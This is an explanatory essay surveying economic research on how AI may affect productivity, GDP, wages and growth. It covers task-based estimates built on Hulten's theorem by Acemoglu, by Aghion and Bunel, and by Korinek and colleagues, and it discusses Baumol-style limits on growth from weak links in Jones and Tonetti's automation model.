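SemiAnalysis applies the same argument to a company that replaces a $10,000 outside personnel service with $10 of AI use, and concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. But if the company keeps its prices the same, GDP does not change, because the service is an intermediate cost, like the flour in a loaf of bread, and the company's extra profit offsets the provider's lost income. GDP may not reflect the gain if the company passes the saving on to its customers and statisticians fail to measure the lower price correctly.

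The value of new work is even harder to measure. The company that now buys 200 literature reviews at $2 each saves $1,998 on the one it would have bought anyway. Each of the other 199 is worth between $2 and $2,000 to the company, since it buys them at the new price but did not at the old one. Together, those 199 could be worth from about $400 to nearly $400,000, while the accounts show $400 of AI spending for all 200.

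Some economists have tried to measure such benefits directly. Graylin cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on GDP-B, a measure that includes what goods are worth to people beyond the price they pay. They estimate that better smartphone cameras alone add about 0.63 percentage points a year to growth in welfare. That is nearly a third of the usual 2 percent growth in income per person, which is surprisingly large for one feature. The estimate also depends on valuing something that people rarely buy separately.

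## Adding up gains task by task

The wages that AI might replace indicate how much work it could take over, but the effect on output also depends on how much cheaper that work becomes. Many economists estimate this effect by multiplying the affected tasks' share of spending by the percentage saved on them. Their predictions still differ widely. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) find a range of 0.1 to about 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year over the next decade.

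### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes:

TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of spending × cost saving)

Suppose invoice processing takes 2 percent of all spending and AI cuts its cost by 30 percent. TFP then rises by 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 percent. If answering customers' questions takes 1 percent of spending and AI cuts its cost by 20 percent, TFP rises by another 0.2 percent.

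The formula leaves out everything firms do in response, such as moving clerks to other work. In a competitive economy this causes little error as long as the change is small. Firms have already put workers and machines where they earn the most, so the last hour of work is worth about the same in every use. Moving a few hours from one task to another barely changes output, so the direct saving is nearly the whole gain. For the same reason, the formula does not include the elasticity of substitution.

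Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, adds that a given cost saving on a task raises TFP by the same amount whether a machine takes over the task or a worker does it faster with AI's help. But the theorem holds total labour fixed, so it assumes that clerks who stop processing invoices find other jobs.

### Acemoglu's four factors

Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the theorem to estimate what AI would add to US productivity over ten years. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

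- AI could do or speed up 20 percent of US work, weighted by pay.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that work within ten years, which comes to 4.6 percent of all work.
- AI saves 27 percent of labour costs where firms use it. This is the average of a trial on short writing tasks (40 percent) and one in customer service (14 percent).
- Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total costs is 14.4 percent.

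0.200 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would therefore be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. At its average pace since 1950, US TFP grows 0.66 percent in under seven months. GDP would rise by 1.16 percent if firms added enough equipment to keep up with output.

Acemoglu considers even 0.66 percent an upper bound, because the trials tested tasks that AI learns easily, where anyone can see whether the result is right. Diagnosing a patient or advising a client is harder to learn, and Acemoglu assumes a saving of 7 percent there, half the customer-service figure. Treating about a quarter of exposed work as hard lowers the total to 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is a guess, since firms had hardly used AI for hard tasks when Acemoglu wrote.

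The 23 percent is the least secure of the four factors. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that recognises images) by Svanberg and colleagues, and Acemoglu applies it to all AI because no other estimate was available. A firm often has to train an image-recognition system for its own purpose, but it can rent a general language model by the month, so the profitable share may be much higher for language models.

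### How researchers rate exposure

Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. They also rated broader work activities by hand to check GPT-4's answers. The ratings cover what language models could do at the time and what they might do with additional software built around them. Each task went into one of five categories, according to how much of it AI could complete at high quality.

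Estimates of how much work is exposed depend on how an economist counts each category of the ratings. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) gets 40 percent from the same ratings that Acemoglu used to get 20 percent.

| Part of the task AI could do | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
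| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 |
| **Exposed share of work** | **20%** | **40%** |

Eloundou and colleagues had also given the categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the task, and left those tasks out. The original definition of that category was 50 to 90 percent, so Arnon's reading fits the ratings better.

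Ratings of this kind date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since reached GPT-6.2. If newer models can do at least 90 percent of every task rated 50 to 90 percent in 2023, Acemoglu's weights would give an exposed share of roughly 36 percent. The ratings were also based on task descriptions, and nobody tested whether AI could do all 19,265 tasks. A description such as "interview applicants" leaves out much of what makes the work difficult, so some ratings were probably too high even in 2023.

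### From 0.66 percent to 6.8 percent

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use Acemoglu's formula but replace his numbers with estimates based on their own reading of the evidence. The table adds their changes one at a time, so each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.200 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 0.66% |
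| More work is exposed | 0.60 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 2.0% |
| AI is profitable for more of it | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 4.3% |
| AI saves more labour | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.535 | 6.4% |
| Labour is a larger part of costs | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 6.8% |

The result is 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Most of the difference comes from the first two changes. The 60 percent exposure figure is from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. The figure measures a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. Rating abilities is a much looser standard, since AI may have an ability that a job needs and still be unable to do the job's tasks.

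Their higher estimate of the share of exposed tasks where AI would be profitable has a better basis. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate the computer-vision study implies that AI would pay for itself in half of exposed tasks after ten years. Acemoglu objects that cheaper chips don't make a whole system cheaper at the same rate, because firms also pay for data and programming. His objection is a reason to expect a share below 50 percent, but the share would stay at 23 percent only if using AI became no cheaper.

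Aghion and Bunel's estimate of a 40 percent labour saving takes into account a trial in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster. Acemoglu left that trial out because he considered it too narrow. Using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for each factor, Aghion and Bunel get a gain of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year.

Raising only the exposure figure in Acemoglu's calculation to Arnon's 40 percent doubles the result to 1.3 percent. Arnon projects a similar gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, but also allows for gradual adoption and savings that grow over time. In Arnon's projection, AI's contribution to growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points a year in the early 2030s, then fades as firms run out of profitable new uses. Growth returns almost to its old rate, but output stays permanently higher than it would have been without AI. By 2075, TFP is 3.7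 percent higher.

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimate gains industry by industry and feed them into a model in which industries buy from one another and spending shifts between them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the OECD estimate at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Acemoglu's formula gives 0.29 points, in the lower part of that range, if 40 percent of work is exposed and firms use AI for half of it.

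Later OECD estimates for seven large economies depend heavily on the speed of adoption and the mix of industries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* estimates 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology industries, and 0.2 to 0.8 points for countries such as Italy and Japan. These figures are for labour productivity, so they are not directly comparable with Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP growth.

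### Five inputs and three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues build a fuller model on the same theorem. It follows the US economy month by month to 2030 and has five main inputs:

- *Tasks affected* is the share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can do or help with.
- *Diffusion* is the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- *Gain per task* is the fall in cost where they use it, measured as a natural logarithm. A gain of 0.45 means 57 percent more work for the same money.
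- *Automation share* is the part of AI's use that is automation. The rest is augmentation.
- *New tasks* is the amount of new human work that appears for each unit of work automated.

The first three inputs, multiplied by a labour share of 0.6, give the approximate TFP gain. In the middle scenario, which the paper calls substantial change, the calculation for 2030 is:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

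That is about 3 percent. The exact solution of the model's equations gives 2.9 percent.

The automation share and new tasks hardly affect TFP, but they largely determine labour's share of income. In this scenario, AI is involved in 12 percent of all work (30 percent × 40 percent). Three-quarters of that is automated, which takes 9 percent of all work away from people. One new task for every four automated gives back 2.25 percent, leaving a net loss of 6.75 percent. That loss alone would lower the labour share from 60 percent to about 56 percent. Other effects in the model nearly cancel out, so the final figure is 56.1 percent.

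GDP rises by 8.3 percent, much more than TFP, because automated work needs machines. The capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which accounts for about 5 percentage points of the GDP gain.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
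| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
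| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of income is a quarter smaller, so total labour income is almost the same. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Among workers, income shifts from cognitive jobs to other jobs. Builders and cooks earn more because the economy needs more of their work and AI does none of it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income, and they know of no precedent for a transfer that large in response to new technology.

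The wage and unemployment figures are less certain than the GDP figures because they depend on how fast the economy can add capital and how fast pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, the average wage falls 9.2 percent below its path without AI if capital is much scarcer than the model's main version assumes, but rises 30.1 percent above that path if investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return. If pay in cognitive jobs adjusts at once, it drops by 42 percent and unemployment barely rises. If it adjusts very slowly, cognitive unemployment reaches 24 percent.

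The Anthropic Institute published the paper. Its parent company, Anthropic, sells the kind of system the model describes, and the estimate of tasks affected in 2026 comes largely from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so the 32 percent is not a forecast. Current data can't show which scenario is closest because all three start from the same mid-2026 estimate, in which people use AI for 1.4 percent of work, and differ little before 2028.

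Karger and colleagues asked economists for probabilities, and on average they gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even if progress is rapid and AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the economists expected GDP growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. The extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent in 2030, without robots. Karger and colleagues had told the economists that regulation and the difficulty of fitting AI into firms could delay its use, whereas the extreme scenario assumes that people use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect.

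### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and converted their answers into the model's inputs. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level on six of them by 2030. Median estimates put people's use of AI at 40 percent of what it can do, and the time saved at about a third on tasks that suit it.

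The researchers ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 19 percent. These figures are the model's output rather than forecasts by respondents, and they depend on how the researchers turned answers into inputs.

One of those conversions looks doubtful. The list of eight tasks implies that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but people in cognitive jobs gave a median answer of 27 percent when asked about their own working hours. With that figure, the tasks affected would make up about 17 percent of all work, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, but they know more about those jobs than about contract law or bookkeeping.

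### Where the method breaks down

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, and a 90 percent fall in a task's cost is a large one. There are two common ways to apply the formula to a large saving. Acemoglu multiplies the task's share of spending by the percentage saved, while Korinek and colleagues use the logarithm of the cost in their approximation. The table compares both with the exact gain for a task that starts with 10 percent of spending, when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

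| Fall in the task's cost | Using the percentage | Using the logarithm | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 25.9% | 15.2% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 58.5% | 20.8% |

The percentage method underestimates the gain because it ignores the benefit of using more of the task once it is cheap. The logarithm overestimates it because it assumes the task's share of spending stays at 10 percent. That share drops to 3.4 percent by the time the cost has fallen by 90 percent, so further savings on the task add less to the gain.

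This error can't explain why Acemoglu's estimate is low. With a total cost saving of 14.4 percent, switching to logarithms raises the result only from 0.66 to 0.72 percent. The error matters much more for estimates that assume huge savings. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's usage data and finds that they differ by a factor of about 16, although in both, the work AI affects accounts for roughly 18 to 20 percent of wages. The experiments show people working 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data imply 9 to 12 times.

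A tenfold speed-up cuts labour time by 90 percent. Replacing 0.27 with 0.90 in Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 2.2 percent, while replacing it with the natural logarithm of ten, 2.3, gives 5.7 percent. Korinek and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by solving their equations exactly. They also start from much smaller gains per task, about a quarter the size of one estimate drawn from Claude conversations.

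The estimates also leave out some sources of growth. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does no physical work, so a warehouse robot or a self-driving lorry adds nothing in any of their scenarios. This is largely why they stop at 2030. In their model, AI does speed up research, but the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent larger in the extreme scenario. New ideas take decades to build up in the model, and better research does not improve AI itself. They think this part of their estimate is probably too low.

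The formula also misses new products, because it weights each task by what people already spend on it. Someone applying it in 1990 would have given smartphones a weight of zero. Arnon's projection omits new products, new tasks and changes in quality, and the basic estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel cover only existing work. All of these estimates may therefore be too low, though nobody can reliably say by how much.

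New products can also do harm. Acemoglu uses an experiment in which students valued social media at $53 a month on average but would have paid $19 a month for everyone they knew to stop using it. Applying that ratio to manipulative advertising, online attacks and the defences against them, he calculates that AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 percent while leaving people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.

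## How tasks that stay human limit growth

If a task that takes 10 percent of spending becomes 99 percent cheaper, output rises by 20.8 percent when σ is 0.5. If the task became free, output would rise by 23.5 percent, and having machines do more of it would add nothing further. Some growth economists expect limits like this to hold back AI's effect on growth for decades. Whether they are right depends mainly on how much output depends on the tasks that people still do, and on how soon machines can do them too.

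### The value of an infinitely productive task

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines could do an unlimited amount of one group of tasks while the amount of every other task stayed the same. Suppose this group takes a share *s* of all spending. Raising both sides of the constant-elasticity production function to the power ρ gives:

Y^ρ = α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The gain follows in three steps:

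- If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so Y₁^ρ shrinks to zero as Y₁ grows without limit.
- Only α₂Y₂^ρ remains. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total equals that group's share of spending, so this term made up 1 − s of the old total.
- The new value of Y^ρ is therefore 1 − s times the old one, and raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the change in output.

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

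Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti assign cognitive labour half of the two-thirds of GDP that workers receive, so s is one third. The last column of the table adds a step that their formula leaves out.

| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | Unlimited cognitive work, and displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +78% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +50% | +125% |
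| 0.75 | +6.2% | +238% | +406% |

For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti report an output gain of 18 percent, slightly below the exact value. At σ = 0.75, output rises 3.4-fold, and at σ = 1 there is no limit. With the broader definition of cognitive work that Korinek and colleagues use, s is about 37 percent and the gain at σ = 0.3 is 22 percent.

The formula holds the amount of all other work constant, so an accountant who loses her job to AI does no other work. If all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the economy would do 1/(1 − s) times as much of that work. The exponent in the formula would then be 1/(1 − σ), which gives the last column and the 23.5 percent above. Few accountants have the skills to work as electricians, so the true figure lies between these two cases. The movement of workers into other jobs also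 helps explain why the GDP gain is much larger in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which displaced workers look for other jobs and investors add capital.

Each of these gains happens only once. Spread over twenty years, a 19 percent rise adds 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and a 78 percent rise adds 2.9.

### From the string quartet to weak links

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol studied why the performing arts kept getting more expensive. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while factory workers produce far more per hour. Factory wages rise with productivity, and orchestras must also raise pay or lose their musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

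Tasks that stay human slow growth. Suppose 100 workers divide equally between making cars and giving concerts, each worker produces one car or one concert, and the public always wants one concert per car. If car workers become ten times as productive, nine workers can make all the cars, the other 91 give concerts, and output rises by 82 percent. If car workers become a hundred times as productive as they were at first, output rises by only another 9 percent, because nearly everyone already gives concerts.

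Michael Kremer's O-ring model, published in 1993, takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, a product requires several tasks, and its expected value depends on all of them going right. With ten tasks that each succeed 99 percent of the time, a firm gets 90 percent of the possible value. If one of the ten succeeds only half the time, the firm gets 46 percent. If machines do nine of the tasks perfectly, the value rises only from 90 to 99 percent, because a person still does the tenth and succeeds 99 percent of the time.

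In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began at least 200 years ago with machines such as the spinning jenny. In their model, growth can explode if machines do every task in both production and research, but tasks that are hard to improve can hold it back even when machines do almost everything else. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later used a similar model to explain why past automation did not steadily raise capital's share of income. In that model, automating more tasks raises the share, but cheaper machines lower it.

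### Measuring past automation

These papers described what could happen. Jones and Tonetti set out to measure how much automation has contributed to US growth, using the equation:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × machines' lead

Baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any gains from other sources, such as higher quality. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Separating the two requires knowing the automation rate, the fraction of human tasks that machines take over each year, which no statistical agency records.

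Jones and Tonetti considered paying research assistants to search the historical literature, then gave the job to Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that looks up sources and writes reports. For each industry, it worked in two stages:

- It listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that firms already needed in 1950. For car makers, examples are attaching tyres and managing the factory.
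- It estimated what percentage of each task machines did at dates about ten years apart. The plain average over all tasks is the automated share.

The automated share of tasks in US private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

When machines take over a task, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. At σ = 0.3, this effect is 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points a year. The productivity of labour, adjusted for changes in its share of income, grew 2.3 percent a year, so baseline growth was about −0.1 percent. Almost all TFP growth therefore came from machines, whose lead is 3.6 points a year.

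It is plausible that people have improved so little in 73 years, because the statistics already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much faster a graduate today could write an essay without a computer than a similar graduate in 1950, and the answer is probably not much.

Strictly, −0.1 percent is an upper bound and 3.6 points is a lower bound. Both depend on the assumption that the tasks machines take over involve, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Multiplying large numbers takes a person a long time and a computer almost none, whereas walking across a cluttered room is easy for a person and hard for a machine.

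### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much growth depended on new automation by calculating what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. In this scenario, machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only at the tasks they already did. As machines get cheaper, their share of income falls to almost zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 percent. Further improvements then add little to overall growth. TFP growth is 1.0 percentage point a year lower than it actually was, a reduction of 87 percent.

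The table shows how the loss varies by industry and with σ. The last two columns give the machines' lead at σ = 0.3, using first the automation rate from ChatGPT and then half that rate.

| Sector (year of freeze) | Growth lost, σ = 0.1 | Growth lost, σ = 0.3 | Growth lost, σ = 0.5 | Machines' lead, points a year | Lead at half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business (1950) | 57% | 87% | 134% | 3.6 | 0.1 |
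| Agriculture (1950) | 22% | 28% | 39% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Computers (1987) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles (1987) | 48% | 57% | 74% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Retail (1987) | 37% | 50% | 73% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Software (1987) | 25% | 50% | 95% | 3.8 | −1.0 |

The industries lose less than business as a whole mainly because most of their freezes start in 1987, so the loss has less time to build up. The calculation assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same rate even with no new tasks to use them on, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted.

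The result depends far more on ChatGPT's estimates than on σ. If the true automation rate was half the estimate, the machines' lead in private business almost disappears, and baseline growth rises to as much as 1.1 percent a year. The method could then reliably attribute only a few percent of TFP growth to automation. Nobody has checked the estimates against an independent count of tasks, and Jones and Tonetti called them the key "weak link" in their results in an earlier draft.

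The share of growth due to automation also depends on the definition. It is zero if one counts only the moment of the switch from worker to machine, which by itself adds nothing to TFP, and 87 percent if one counts everything the economy would have lost without new automation since 1950. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the two economists' online seminar talk, puts it at "around half".

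### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then use their accounts of the past to model the future. Research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines make it profitable to automate more tasks, which raises output. The economy spends a fixed share of that output on research, and so produces more ideas.

They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In one version, machines' productivity keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in private business, so it doubles relative to people's about every 19 years. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, which widens the gap to 9.5 points and shortens the doubling time to about seven years.

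| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible, so the equations stop making sense at that point, but the result does mean that growth has become extremely fast. The computer version avoids infinite income only if people always do some essential tasks. It also starts at twice the usual US growth rate, so it does not describe the economy of 2020. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect the effect of AI to be a mixture of both.

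The model also allows for three long-run cases: people always do 3 percent of tasks, they do none after some date, or their share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the private-business version, the choice of case makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task. If people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve in the model.

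If the human share only shrinks towards zero, the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi):

Φ = research response × (people's gain + 0.57 × machines' gain)

The research response is how much the stock of ideas eventually grows when research spending rises by 1 percent. It is set at one third of a percent because new ideas get harder to find. The two gains are how much a 1 percent larger stock of ideas improves people and how much it improves machines. The figure 0.57 is capital's long-run income divided by labour's.

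Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1. In the private-business version, Φ is ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13), or 0.95. In the computer version, 9.96 replaces 4.13, which raises Φ to 2.06. With Φ at 0.95 and the population growing 1 percent a year, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but this takes so long that people alive today would see only slightly faster growth.

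These results come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which carries a warning that the numbers may change. They had already changed since the January version, which put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend rather than 13 percent, and the machines' lead at 5 points or more in every sector rather than 3. Jones and Tonetti issued another version in November.

### Physical work as the limit

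Jones and Tonetti's weak links can be any tasks that machines do badly. The Brookings Institution paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) focuses on physical work. It divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court belong to the physical sector, although they require a lot of thought. The intelligence sector is still large, since about 60 percent of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

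Output requires both intelligence and physical work. A cook needs a recipe, but a better recipe can improve dinner only so much. Better software can help a car plant waste less steel, but the machines still have a maximum speed. If the amount of physical work stays the same, each further increase in intelligence adds less to output, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation.

One growth model uses an elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical work from Oberfield and Raval's study of capital and labour in manufacturing, whose estimates range from 0.5 to 0.7. If intelligence earned half of all income, unlimited intelligence would double output at 0.5 and multiply it by five at 0.7. The evidence is indirect, because the study covers machines and factory workers rather than thinking and physical work.

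Their other evidence is mixed. It is relevant that computers became vastly cheaper but added only moderately to growth. They also point out that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, but this shows what happens when one person in an otherwise unchanged economy is cleverer, and little about the effect of millions of additional AI engineers who could design better factories and robots.

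In the model's main version, automating intelligence tasks first raises wages, because cheaper intelligence makes physical workers more valuable. It later lowers them, because so many people move into physical work that competition among them pushes pay down. Wages can fall only if the intelligence sector's share of employment also falls, so economists can treat a decline in that share as an early warning sign.

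This result depends on how fast AI capital grows. If the stock doubles every six months, wages rise until AI has replaced everyone in the intelligence sector, and then level off. Easier substitution between the sectors raises output but lowers wages late in the process, because virtual services then compete with the physical work that people have moved into. More investment in physical capital helps in either case, since it makes physical workers more productive.

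### How well the evidence pins down σ

Both models depend on elasticities below 1, and the exact value matters a great deal. Economists estimate such elasticities by observing how firms change their mix of machines and workers when relative costs change, usually by modest amounts. AI could cut the cost of some tasks by 99 percent, and the models assume for convenience that firms would respond to such a large change in the same proportion.

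The history of automation provides a rough check on σ. If σ is 0.5 and machines took over tasks as fast as ChatGPT estimated, baseline growth since 1950 was at most −0.9 percent a year. That would mean that for 73 years people got steadily worse at their tasks, or the economy got steadily worse at using its resources. This seems unlikely, so either σ is below 0.5 or machines took over tasks more slowly than ChatGPT estimated.

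A higher σ would matter less for this century than the table of one-off gains suggests. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, σ = 0.5 raises Φ in the private-business version from about 1 to 1.3, enough for growth to explode eventually. Their rough formula for timing puts the explosion about 170 years away in that version and 23 years away in the computer version. How fast machines improve therefore affects the date much more than σ does.

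The elasticity may also change as firms reorganise. Baumol's quartet still needs four players, but a recording lets millions hear one performance. Kording and Marinescu note that progress may keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones in this way, which would raise substitutability over time. Jones and Tonetti would probably reply that their model already covers such changes as automation, because playing music for an audience is still the same task and a machine now does most of it.

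Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in their model ideas improve machines equally at all tasks. In practice, companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever holds production back. If plumbers become the scarcest workers in the economy, a plumbing robot becomes the most profitable thing to invent. The model includes part of this response, because higher wages lead firms to automate tasks that weren't worth automating before. But it doesn't let inventors choose to work on the plumbing robot, so it probably underestimates how quickly the economy gets past a weak link.

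Consumers' spending choices can also limit growth. Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth of 10 percent or more requires people to keep spending heavily on the things machines make. People may instead spend the money automation saves them on goods that need scarce land or materials, or on services they want from a person. A family that saves $2,000 a year on accounting and legal advice might spend it on childcare. Moll and Imas expect AI capabilities to keep rising very fast but consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They don't consider that a small effect, because an economy growing 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years.

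### Whether AI improves the remaining tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine either does a task or has no part in it. Coey points out that people and AI often do a task together. If AI helped people do the remaining tasks faster, these weak links would limit output less. At σ = 0.3, if machines could do unlimited cognitive work and people did everything else 20 percent faster, output would rise by 43 percent, compared with 19 percent without the speedup.

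An electrician who uses AI to locate a fault has automated the diagnosis but still replaces the cable by hand, no faster than before. Jones and Tonetti would probably treat this like the accountant's spreadsheet. Jones makes a similar point about computers, which invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti's historical results support this view, since they find almost no improvement in human tasks after 1950. However, that finding disappears if the automation rate was half as high as ChatGPT estimated.

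Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input, with a stock that grows through its own investment. Jones and Tonetti can reasonably reply that a system that does a task in place of a person already counts as capital in their model. Digital workers would change the results only if their numbers or abilities grew much faster than those of earlier machines.

### Whether past machines are a guide to AI

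In a July 2026 post, Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to carry over what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect.

The disagreement is largely about robots. Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. His evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long computer tasks and that robots have become more dexterous. The trend in computer tasks is strong evidence about cognitive work, but extending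 it to wiring and nursing is a guess, because robots must also be cheap, reliable and safe around people, and companies must build millions of them.

A shortage of energy would limit output in the same way as a shortage of electricians, so σ still matters once the remaining weak links are no longer human, contrary to what McCluskey argues. But he is right that the kind of weak link matters, because robots can build more power stations, whereas the number of workers grows only as fast as the population.

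The computer version of Jones and Tonetti's model already allows for a sharp break with the past, but even then the explosion takes about 40 years from 2020. The last tasks to be automated cause most of the delay. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach a similar result in *Data-Driven Automation*, using a model in which machines learn from data. Even when machines eventually take over every task, the human share declines ever more slowly. It might halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. With investment in capital, growth still explodes, while wages stagnate.

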